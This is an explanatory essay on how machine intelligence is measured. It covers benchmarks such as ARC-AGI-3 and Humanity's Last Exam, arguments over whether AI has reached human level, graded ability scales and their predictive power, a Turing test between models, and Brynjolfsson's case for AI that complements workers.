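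The Dartmouth definition allows for these revisions because it depends on what people would call intelligent. Gonçalves considers this an advantage because it let researchers move between techniques and tasks without redefining their field each time.

#### ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam

Designers of new benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail. ARC-AGI-3 puts players into unfamiliar, game-like environments without telling them the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that, at the benchmark's release, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

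*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a test of the same name, made up of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. The best score at the time was 8 per cent. This score and the one for ARC-AGI-3 date from when each test was introduced, and don't show how well models do now.

"Human level" means something different on each test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of tasks people can do, so human level is the top of its scale, though any one person may not be able to solve every environment. No single person could answer most of Humanity's Last Exam, because it draws on the knowledge of many specialists. A model that answered three-quarters of its questions would score well above any individual but below the specialists taken together.

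### Why Pac-Man scores can't measure intelligence

A score far above the human line doesn't show how much more intelligent a machine is. Hernández-Orallo uses the example of a program that reached the maximum Pac-Man score of 999,990 points. The best human score in his comparison is 266,330 and the average is 15,693. Dividing the program's score by each gives

$$\frac{999{,}990}{266{,}330} \approx 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{999{,}990}{15{,}693} \approx 64.$$

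It would be absurd to conclude that the program is 4 times as intelligent as the best player and 64 times as intelligent as the average one. By the same reasoning, the best player would be 17 times as intelligent as the average player.

Hernández-Orallo calls the ratio meaningless because game designers choose their scoring scales arbitrarily. If the designers had given every player 100,000 points for starting, people would play exactly as before, but the two ratios would fall to about 3 and 9.5. Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem, since 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

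The maximum score also limits what the ratios can measure. A second program might reach 999,990 in half the time, or while playing a harder version of the game, and its ratios would still be 4 and 64. The scores do show that the first program plays Pac-Man better than the people in the comparison. We would have to test its other abilities separately, preferably on scales that don't depend on a human reference.

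### Chen and colleagues say human level is here

Chen, Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments. The paper starts from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Philosophers quote this definition in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

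Erika Johnson explains in her article for UC San Diego that the authors look for both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. They don't ask a machine to be perfect or to master everything, since no person meets that standard. It also needn't work like a human brain or exceed human abilities.

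Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. We judge that other people have general intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
2. Current language models give us evidence of the same kind, and more of it than we ask of most people.
3. We should not demand more of machines than of people.
4. Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

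They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. In February 2026 they judged that models had reached the first two levels.

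Some critics object that language models only recombine what they have read and must therefore fail on truly new problems. If a model made the kind of discovery that the superhuman level requires, that would be strong evidence against this objection.

Chen and colleagues accept that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence. They rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. This is a sensible way to reach a yes-or-no answer about something that comes in degrees. We can say that some men are definitely bald without knowing how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. The method works only if language models are close enough to the clear cases, and critics of Chen and colleagues dispute that they are.

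#### Objections and answers

Chen and colleagues reject the claim that intelligence requires a body. They argue that people would recognise intelligence in an alien who communicated only by radio, and they also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that this fits badly with their definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, an alien who only talks might lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" allows such exceptions, but then they would need to explain which tasks a machine may miss. Hawking is also a poor example, because he had a body and decades of experience living in it.

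They answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner is unconvinced. He thinks general intelligence, as opposed to intelligence of some kind, plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them. The oracle is a counterexample only if one already agrees that its intelligence is *general*.

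Chen and colleagues have better answers to two complaints about learning and mistakes. The first complaint is that a language model needs far more examples than a child. Their reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The second is that models state falsehoods confidently, to which they reply that people with false memories do too. Elisa Freschi objects that models make mistakes no person would make. She is right, but this shows that models think differently from people or have different weaknesses, which Chen and colleagues already accept.

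The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacks the first step of the argument. When we infer intelligence from someone's conversation, he says, we also know that the speaker is human, so we can assume that something like our own thinking produced the words. He compares this to judging at a glance that a piece of fruit in a shop grew on a plant. A glance is normally enough, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. He cites Block's look-up table to show that good answers alone can't establish that a speaker is intelligent.

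Maudlin is right that a machine's origin is relevant evidence, and ignoring it doesn't make us fairer. But it can only lower our initial confidence that the machine reasons. As the machine solves more new and varied problems, it gets harder to believe that it is merely imitating, and a complete table of stored answers wouldn't fit in the universe. This supports the conclusion that models reason in some sense. It doesn't show that they are conscious, but Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't require them to be.

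They also assume that people have general intelligence in the first place. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has denied that there is any such thing, in people or machines. She sees only trade-offs, for example between pursuing a fixed goal efficiently and exploring out of curiosity, as children do. Chen told Johnson that models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans" do. Gopnik could agree with that statement and still hold that neither people nor models have general intelligence.

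### Denning says it may be out of reach

In *Turing's Mistake* (2026), Denning blames Turing for the ideas that human intelligence can exist without a body and that an imitation game can confirm machine intelligence. His publisher summarises the book in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. The argument is about tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. A virtuoso violinist, for instance, can't tell a beginner how to play beautifully. Denning also counts common sense, dealing with other people, feelings and perceptions, and culture as tacit knowledge.

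His reasoning is roughly this:

1. A computer can use only what has a physical encoding that it can process.
2. Nobody can put tacit knowledge into such a form.
3. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
4. Therefore, no computer can reach human-level intelligence.

Denning's best evidence for the second step is Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common-sense facts for computers. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, and he says they still weren't enough to turn expert systems into experts. Cyc is a serious problem for the Dartmouth conjecture that people can describe intelligence precisely enough to simulate it.

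Tacit knowledge is much less of a problem for machines that learn from examples. Most of us can't explain how we recognise a friend's face, but no programmer has to explain it to a neural network, which adjusts itself until it sorts photographs correctly and ends up with an encoding that nobody wrote. So the fact that people can't articulate a skill doesn't show that a computer can't acquire it. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop "machine tacit knowledge" that people can't understand. If they can, then computers can have some kinds of tacit knowledge, and he needs a separate argument that they can't acquire the human kind.

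Current AI abilities count against some of his examples. People can't fully explain how they recognise things, yet as early as 2015 a vision model exceeded estimated human performance at classifying objects, according to Scientific American. Chen and colleagues also credit language models with competent practical reasoning, which is hard without common sense.

Denning also writes that language models "will not attain the objective of the Turing test", but GPT-4.5 had already won 73 per cent of its three-party rounds in 2025. He may mean that a machine's thought will never be indistinguishable from a person's, however well it talks. In that case no conversation could prove him wrong, and his disagreement with Chen and colleagues isn't about what machines can do.

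His claim about physical skill and feeling is harder to test this way. He says that a robot might copy a violinist's movements but, having no biological body, couldn't grasp how the musician feels while playing. This is close to Jefferson's objection from consciousness. He may be right, but lacking an experience people have wouldn't by itself make machines less intelligent, just as a deaf mathematician is no less intelligent for being unable to hear a violin. Denning still expects networks of machines to develop an intelligence alien to ours that could cause people severe problems.

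### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a test that could check companies' claims. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and programs such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls and receiving feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

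The judge doesn't reveal the tasks in advance. Ng thinks this would keep developers from adjusting their models to fit the test, as they commonly do with published benchmarks. Secrecy also preserves the interrogator's freedom to ask anything, which he likes about Turing's game. Unlike Turing's machine, Ng's doesn't have to hide what it is, so it doesn't need to make typing errors.

But the test is pass-or-fail and compares the machine with humans. It comes closer than Turing's to making the replacement of people the goal, because the machine passes by doing an employee's job. Ng also doesn't specify how many jobs a machine must do, and a week in a call centre would show only that it could work in a call centre. If a judge set twenty jobs and the machine matched professionals at eighteen, it would fail a strict version of the test, even though employers hiring for any of those eighteen would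 be very interested in it. A list of the twenty results would be more useful than a single pass or fail.

Ng would be pleased if every current system failed, because he thinks exaggerated claims put students off subjects worth studying and mislead company bosses about what to invest in. A yes-or-no test is well suited to countering such claims, because when people announce that they have reached a goal, others can reasonably ask whether they have.

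### "The next Turing tests"

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question Chen and colleagues asked. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. It adds that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as a single thing.

Hernández-Orallo and six others make a fuller case in "The next Turing tests", an article that *Science* published in August 2026. They shared the title with a conference at King's College, Cambridge, in October 2025, where speakers had looked for alternatives to the test. (At a separate meeting in London that month, scholars wanted simply to retire it. The computer scientist Alan Kay suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's needed a fairly short one, according to Communications of the ACM's *Why It's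 Time to Sunset the Turing Test*.)

Gopnik was in Cambridge when she made her remark about trade-offs, according to *Imitation and Intelligence* (Forward, 2025). Tom Griffiths, who later co-wrote the article, explained why models have such uneven abilities. Models do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and when the type of task was common in their training data. Testers can measure this with pairs of tasks that differ only in how common they are. For example, they might ask a model to decode a message with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher that is popular online, and then one with every letter shifted 12 places. A person who can decode the first message can also decode the second.

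#### Diversity, partnership and systemicity

CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre, summarises the three standpoints the article proposes for judging AI. One is diversity, which means asking whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, rather than ranking it on a single scale of intelligence. For example, a program that transcribes doctors' notes must get drug names right but needn't be able to write a poem.

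Judging a system as a partner means asking whether people are better off for working with it, including in the long run. A student who writes better essays with a chatbot may have become a better writer, or may no longer be able to write without it. Telling these cases apart requires testing the student with and without the chatbot, because testing the chatbot alone or grading the essays can't distinguish them.

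Systemicity concerns effects on society beyond the immediate user. Suppose a chatbot helps job applicants write more impressive letters. An applicant who uses it gains an advantage over those who don't. Once they all use it, employers can no longer learn much from the letters, and applicants who used to stand out by writing well are worse off. Testing the chatbot with one applicant would show only the benefit.

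These standpoints address different features of the either-or comparison. Diversity uses a profile of abilities instead of a single pass mark and a human yardstick, and partnership looks at how machines can help people instead of replacing them. Systemicity adds benefit to society, which none of the other proposals measures. It is the hardest to turn into a test, because people disagree about what benefits society and the effects may take years to appear.

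#### What would the new tests measure?

The conference produced more specific suggestions. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, in *From Imitation to Insight*, recommend a set of tests covering how a system arrives at its answers, how well it learns with limited resources, whether it understands causes, its social effects, and its energy use. To test learning, for instance, researchers might put a system in an unfamiliar environment and count the attempts it needs to discover what matters there.

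People remain the standard in parts of this portfolio. The suggested tests of learning take children as their model. To examine how a system arrives at its answers, Villegas Moreno and colleagues would compare its response times and errors with normal human ranges, which could show that a machine gives human-like answers through a process unlike ours. This helps show whether a machine thinks as we do, but a machine outside the human range might still think well.

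A portfolio also leaves the decisions to people. A hospital with a detailed profile of a program that reads X-rays must either use it or not, and will need its own pass mark, such as the share of fractures the program may miss. A sensible starting point is the share its radiologists miss now. Comparing the program with people is reasonable here because the hospital has to choose between them or find a way to combine them, and it can compare them on this one task without deciding whether the program has human-level intelligence.

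## Measuring abilities on graded scales

José Hernández-Orallo has wanted to replace the Turing test with a graded measurement since 2000. In his paper that year, "Beyond the Turing Test", he asked for intelligence tests that were non-Boolean, factorial, non-anthropocentric, computational and meaningful.

A non-Boolean test gives a degree instead of a pass or a fail. A factorial test measures several abilities separately, and a non-anthropocentric test doesn't use people as the reference. A computational test is based on the idea that intelligence is a kind of information processing. A test is meaningful if the testers know what they are measuring, which was arguably not true of the Loebner Prize judges.

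The first three demands would remove the pass mark, the single score and the use of humans as the standard. None of the five demands is about replacing people with machines, so a company could use a test that met all five to decide which employees to replace.

His own idea was to build test questions from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, a million zeros are simple because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits are complex because the program has to contain practically all of them.

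### Universal intelligence

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, and concluded that most of them were getting at an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts and receives rewards, and an environment might be a maze or a game of chess. Their formula is

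$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$, written $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is a weighted sum of the total reward $V_\mu^\pi$ that the agent can expect in each environment $\mu$ in the set $E$. This set contains all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited. The weight of each environment is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

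An environment's weight halves with every extra bit in the program it needs. One that needs 110 bits gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that needs 100. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* explains that some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no general procedure can find $K$. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. Researchers can test an agent on a sample of environments and use a rougher measure of complexity, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure itself as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

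The score also depends on the programming language. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), someone who can choose the language can make almost the whole score depend on any single environment. In a language where one symbol meant "chess", universal intelligence would be mostly skill at chess. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice, for example to the language of the simplest possible machine. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that very simple problems would still dominate the total.

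Universal intelligence is a graded, computational measure that is defined without reference to people. But it isn't factorial, because it gives an agent a single number even if the agent does very well in some environments and very badly in others.

### How the general scales work

Twenty-five years after his five demands, Hernández-Orallo was part of a team that wrote marking guides instead of using shortest programs. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues described the method in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026.

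The researchers began by writing 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one kind of demand a question can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge, for example of the natural sciences or of everyday life. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to work through, which make it harder without requiring deeper thought. Ten easy sums, for example, are harder to get entirely right than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

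Each rubric has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three sample questions per level. In a well-known psychological test, people have to say where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without Sally seeing. This question might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75 per cent for a multiple-choice question with four options.

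Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o read each question alongside each rubric and chose a level, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings.

Then they gave the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. To find a model's ability in, say, natural science, they looked at its answers to questions at each level of that scale, leaving out any question that made a higher demand of another kind. Success generally falls as the demand rises, and they fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

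$$P(\text{success at level } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s(d-a)}}.$$

Here $s$ is how steeply success falls as the level rises, and $a$ is the model's ability, meaning the level at which it succeeds half the time. LLaMa-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If $s$ were 1, a model with that ability would correctly answer 79 per cent of questions at level 3 and 33 per cent at level 5.

The same model answered 62 per cent of those natural-science questions correctly overall, but this average depends on the mix of questions as much as on the model. If the testers had included many more copies of the level-5 questions, the average would have dropped below 40 per cent, while the model's ability would have stayed at 4.3.

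This explains some of the contradictory reports about whether AI can reason. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says in its summary *ADeLe* that the same model can score above 90 per cent on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15 per cent on a demanding one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the debate as resolved, because AI can reason "but only to a point". The study replaces the yes-or-no question with a better one, about how demanding a task AI can reason through. Searle would still deny that any number of correct answers amounted to understanding.

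The ratings also showed that many benchmarks test things their makers didn't intend. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on several other abilities, so a model could fail it for reasons that have little to do with logic.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose Model A has an ability of 5 in logical reasoning and 1 in medical knowledge, while Model B has the reverse. They take a test of 100 questions. Half are logic puzzles at level 3 that require no medical knowledge, and half are medical questions at level 3 that require no logic.

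With $s = 1$, a model correctly answers 88 per cent of the questions two levels below its ability and 12 per cent of those two levels above it. Model A therefore gets 44 puzzles and 6 medical questions right, and Model B gets 6 puzzles and 44 medical questions right, so both score 50 per cent.

A hospital is considering the models for three jobs. The table is based on the assumption that a model's chance of success depends on the demand it is least able to meet.

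| Job | Logic level | Medical level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetabling the operating theatres | 3 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Listing a drug's side effects | 0 | 3 | 12% | 88% |
| Working out which diagnosis fits a set of test results | 3 | 3 | 12% | 12% |

The average gives no reason to prefer either model for the first two jobs, though for each job one model is excellent and the other useless. It is even more misleading for the third job, because a score of 50 per cent suggests an even chance of success, but both models will usually fail. The profiles also suggest different remedies. A medical reference book might help Model A, but it wouldn't do much for Model B.

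### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues used a more complex method than the rule in the table. For each language model, they trained a separate random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on the 19 ratings of each question and on whether the model had answered correctly. They then used it to estimate the model's chance of success on questions that weren't in the training data.

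Zhou and colleagues' main measure of accuracy is the AUROC. This is the probability that the forecast gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. For comparison, they trained two other predictors on the text of the questions, one using lists of numbers that represent words and the other using a language model.

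| New to the predictor | From the 19 ratings | From word numbers | From a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On new questions from familiar tasks, the predictor using the ratings did no better than the language model, though it took four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. The ratings had an advantage on less familiar material. On new benchmarks, the predictor using numerical representations of words did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned which words went with easy questions in the old benchmarks.

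Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88 per cent in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. The preprint gives an AUROC for GPT-4o of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. If the 88 per cent comes from the first AUROC, it isn't the share of forecasts that were correct. That share would be a poor measure for a strong model anyway, because OpenAI's o1 answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, and a program that always predicted success would have been right just as often.

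Forecasts for o1 were also among those that worsened most, falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues blame this partly on a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Models have improved a lot since then, so the shortage matters more now. The proposed solution is a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to 10 and beyond, for questions that the first set rates 5+. The old scores would still be valid, unlike when researchers replace one benchmark with another.

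In *Scales++*, a separate team (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used ratings on 16 of the scales to choose small, varied samples of questions from large benchmarks. With 2 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they could predict a model's score on the whole exam with an average error of 2.9 percentage points.

### Grading machines against a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also produce a profile of abilities, but they compare it with a human's. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They adapt tasks that psychologists give to people and base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities. Each of ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

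| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Neither could keep learning from its experiences the way a new employee does. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers disguise this weakness by letting models read very large amounts of text at once, which is expensive and won't work for a job that takes weeks.

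The profile is informative, but the total depends heavily on the equal weights. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would score 51. If the testers left that ability out and rescaled the rest, GPT-5 would score 63. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that under equal weighting a system can earn 9 points for speed while unable to retain anything. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that it could mislead for this reason, and recommend publishing the profile alongside the total.

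The human reference also limits what the scores can measure. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would score no higher there. A blind professor couldn't get more than 90 points. These limits matter little for comparing an AI with a particular sort of adult, but they are awkward for a definition of *general* intelligence. The paper states that its definition is about human-level AI, a phrase that Brynjolfsson, a co-author, avoids in his own essay.

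The definition still sets a pass mark, at the very top of the scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system must match the adult across the whole profile, so the uneven models of 2025 don't qualify. Chen and colleagues require only "almost all" cognitive tasks, so they could decide that a system with one or two gaps does qualify.

### A Turing test without people

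An imitation test could also use something other than a human as its reference. Hernández-Orallo argued in 2020 that machines should eventually replace people both as the thing to imitate and as the judges. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines such a test for any two agents that can exchange messages.

Call the agents A and B. A copy of B acts as the judge and talks to one hidden partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is A, under instructions to imitate B. If $p(A,B)$ is the probability that the judge identifies the partner correctly, then

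$$d(A,B) = p(A,B) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

measures how distinguishable A is from B, in B's eyes. A judge who is right 65 times in 100 has an advantage of 0.15 over guessing. A passes if the advantage is no greater than some small number $\varepsilon$ that the testers choose. The ordinary two-party Turing test is the special case in which A is a machine and B is a person.

The result can change when A and B swap places. A strong chess program can imitate a weak one by choosing bad moves, but the weak one can't imitate the strong one because it can't find the good moves. Because of this asymmetry, the test might provide some information about ability.

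A can fail to imitate B however capable it is. For example, if every copy of B knows a password that A doesn't, the judge can tell them apart by asking for it. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore define a version of the test in which A may question a copy of B beforehand, so it can ask for the password.

They tried the test on nine language models and combined the results into ratings like those used for chess players. The ratings grouped the models in much the same way as standard benchmarks do. This is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found hardly any link between passing for human and performing well. The most likely explanation is that the language models acting as judges asked more questions about science and logic than human interrogators do, so they could identify imitators that couldn't answer.

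Style could mislead judges. In one game, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was imitating Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The judge, another copy of Claude, asked whether it was exaggerating its "Claude-ness", and Gemini admitted that it was. The judge found the admission typical of a thoughtful Claude, became more suspicious because everything fitted so well, but then decided that its partner was Claude.

This test removes people from the comparison more completely than the general scales do, but it keeps the forced choice and still rewards similarity. If A is easy to distinguish from B, one can't tell from the number alone whether A is less capable, is more capable or only uses different words. The test is better suited to comparing whole systems than to measuring what either can do.

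### Who decides what a question demands?

People and GPT-4o give similar ratings on the general scales, which is some evidence that the scales measure something objective, even though people wrote them and a language model applies them. Zhou and colleagues had five members of their own team rate 900 questions, with three people rating each question. On an index where 0.7 conventionally counts as good agreement, agreement among the raters averaged 0.83. After the raters discussed their differences, agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

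This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as their authors would, but not that the rubrics identify what makes a question hard for a machine. The forecasts are better evidence of that, because arbitrary ratings wouldn't predict success on benchmarks the predictor had never seen. But a scale can predict success and still have the wrong name. One called "critical thinking" might predict success only because its ratings go up whenever a question is difficult.

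The scales also depend on people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ should be able to answer a question at level $l$, which means one in ten at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. People supply the unit, much as horses did for engine power, and measuring an engine in horsepower doesn't imply that it resembles a horse or should be limited to 1 horsepower. Using people as a unit relies on the human comparison much less than asking whether a machine has reached the level of an adult.

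A unit has to be the same size everywhere, but this one isn't yet. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who include several of the original authors, compared the ratings with people's results on school and reasoning tests. If the rule of thumb were right, each step up a scale would divide the number of people who succeed by 10. They estimated that a step divides it by about 17 for attention, about 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension, where the supposedly harder questions were hardly any harder. An ability of 4 in attention is therefore not equivalent to an ability of 4 in comprehension, although a profile drawn as a wheel with 18 spokes makes them look equivalent.

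Nobody has measured success rates for the whole world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate them from the results of groups who had taken the tests. When they checked this method by having models infer a test's overall results from those of a subgroup, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one reasoning test but 12 to 16 on an international test of school mathematics and science. I would trust the scales more for comparing two models' logic than for comparing one model's logic with its reading.

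### Do machines have separate abilities?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as odd that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence with so little reference to this work. If machines had a strong *g*, a profile of their separate abilities would add little to a single score. Bean and colleagues mention earlier research that did find a single dominant factor in models, closely tied to model size.

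In the ability profiles from Zhou and colleagues' study, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models that work through a problem step by step before answering, including some small ones. A small model of this kind can reason better than a much larger one that knows more, and no single score can represent both facts.

It is less clear that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities. A predictor that used only six of the scales did nearly as well as one that used them all. The scale for forming concepts and abstractions overlaps heavily with those for logic and critical thinking, at least in the questions tested. The scores for understanding other minds are based on only about 300 questions.

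Categories developed for human abilities may also be the wrong way to divide up the abilities of machines. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they thought measuring these would reveal little about an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues drew on the same psychological theory but gave each of these two abilities a tenth of the total score.

### Where to draw the line

Anyone who has to decide whether to use a machine still needs a threshold, and an ability score is easy to misread as one. An ability of 4.3 doesn't mean that a model can be relied on up to level 4.3, where it fails half the time. To find the highest level at which it succeeds with probability $p$, one rearranges the formula for the curve:

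$$d = a - \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Someone writing a pub quiz, who will check the answers anyway, might accept an 80 per cent chance of a correct answer. If the model's ability is 4.3 and the steepness is 1, as before, they could use it for questions up to about level 2.9. A poisons helpline that insisted on 99 per cent would get a limit of −0.3, which is below the bottom of the scale, so it shouldn't use the model at all. The threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, so two people can reach opposite decisions from the same profile without disagreeing about the machine. When the University of Reading applied a threshold of 30 per cent to Eugene Goostman, no particular decision depended on the result.

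A single threshold isn't enough for some traits, because having more of them is not always better. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies, on scales from −3 to +3, and gives each task a lower and an upper limit. For example, an assistant whose caution is below the lower limit might delete a folder without asking, while one whose caution is above the upper limit might ask permission to open it.

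## The Turing Trap: the argument for AI that complements people

A company that knows exactly what a machine can do might use that knowledge to help its staff or to decide whom to dismiss. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson argues that engineers, firms and governments all lean too far towards replacing people, and that the goal of human-like AI, which he traces to Turing's test, makes this worse. He uses "automation" to mean having a machine do a person's task and "augmentation" to mean using it to help the person do more.

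### From imitation to weak bargaining power

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers who set out to imitate people build machines that can do what people already do.
2. Employers can use those machines in place of workers.
3. Workers whom an employer can easily replace are in a weak position to ask for more pay or a say in decisions.
4. Wealth and then political power therefore pass to the people who control the machines.
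5. Everyone else no longer has the power to change the arrangement.

The last step makes it a trap. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its wealth widely, but people who lived on their share would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the technology. He compares this with free trade, which economists supported on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers. The winners grew more powerful and largely did not compensate them.

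The third step depends on the difference between substitutes and complements. Suppose a translator brings in £300 a day for her agency. If software can do the same work for £50 a day, the agency has no reason to pay her more than £50. Suppose instead that the software is useless without a translator but lets her do twice as much work. She then brings in £600 a day, and the agency loses all of it if she leaves, so she can ask for a good part of the increase.

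Complementing a machine gives a worker bargaining power only if she is also hard to replace with another person. A translator can't ask for much if a hundred others can use the same software equally well. Brynjolfsson partly addresses this by emphasising knowledge. No employer can own what an experienced worker has in her head, but once someone turns that knowledge into data, a company can own it, copy it and collect it in one place.

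### Robot cashiers and a new kind of bookshop

Brynjolfsson also thinks that automation creates less wealth than augmentation. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines that did all the work of his day, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and horse-drawn carts, and they would have had no modern medicine. Most of the value economies have created since then comes from new goods and services, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

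His modern example is bookselling. If Jeff Bezos had put robot cashiers in existing bookshops, he would have cut costs a little. Amazon instead combined people and machines in a new way, and gave customers a far larger selection, reviews and ordering at any hour.

Both examples conflate the distinction between old and new tasks with the distinction between machines that replace people and machines that need them. A laboratory with no staff could discover a new drug, and a better shovel helps someone with an old task. The examples show that new tasks create more value than cheaper versions of old ones, but not that people will do the new tasks. Brynjolfsson's historical evidence is more relevant. Jet engines greatly increased the passenger-miles each pilot could fly, yet demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He adds that past performance doesn't guarantee future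 results.

### Why engineers, firms and governments favour automation

Engineers like to copy human abilities because they know the tasks people do are possible and useful. A professor looking for a student project can choose something people already do, which is easier than inventing a task that no person or machine has done.

Managers can replace a worker with a machine without reorganising anything else, and can easily measure whether the machine does the task better. Wages are also the largest item in almost every company's budget. But automating a whole job is hard. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Reading mammograms, for instance, is one of 27 tasks in a radiologist's job, and the others include comforting worried patients. The study predates today's language models, so its finding may be out of date.

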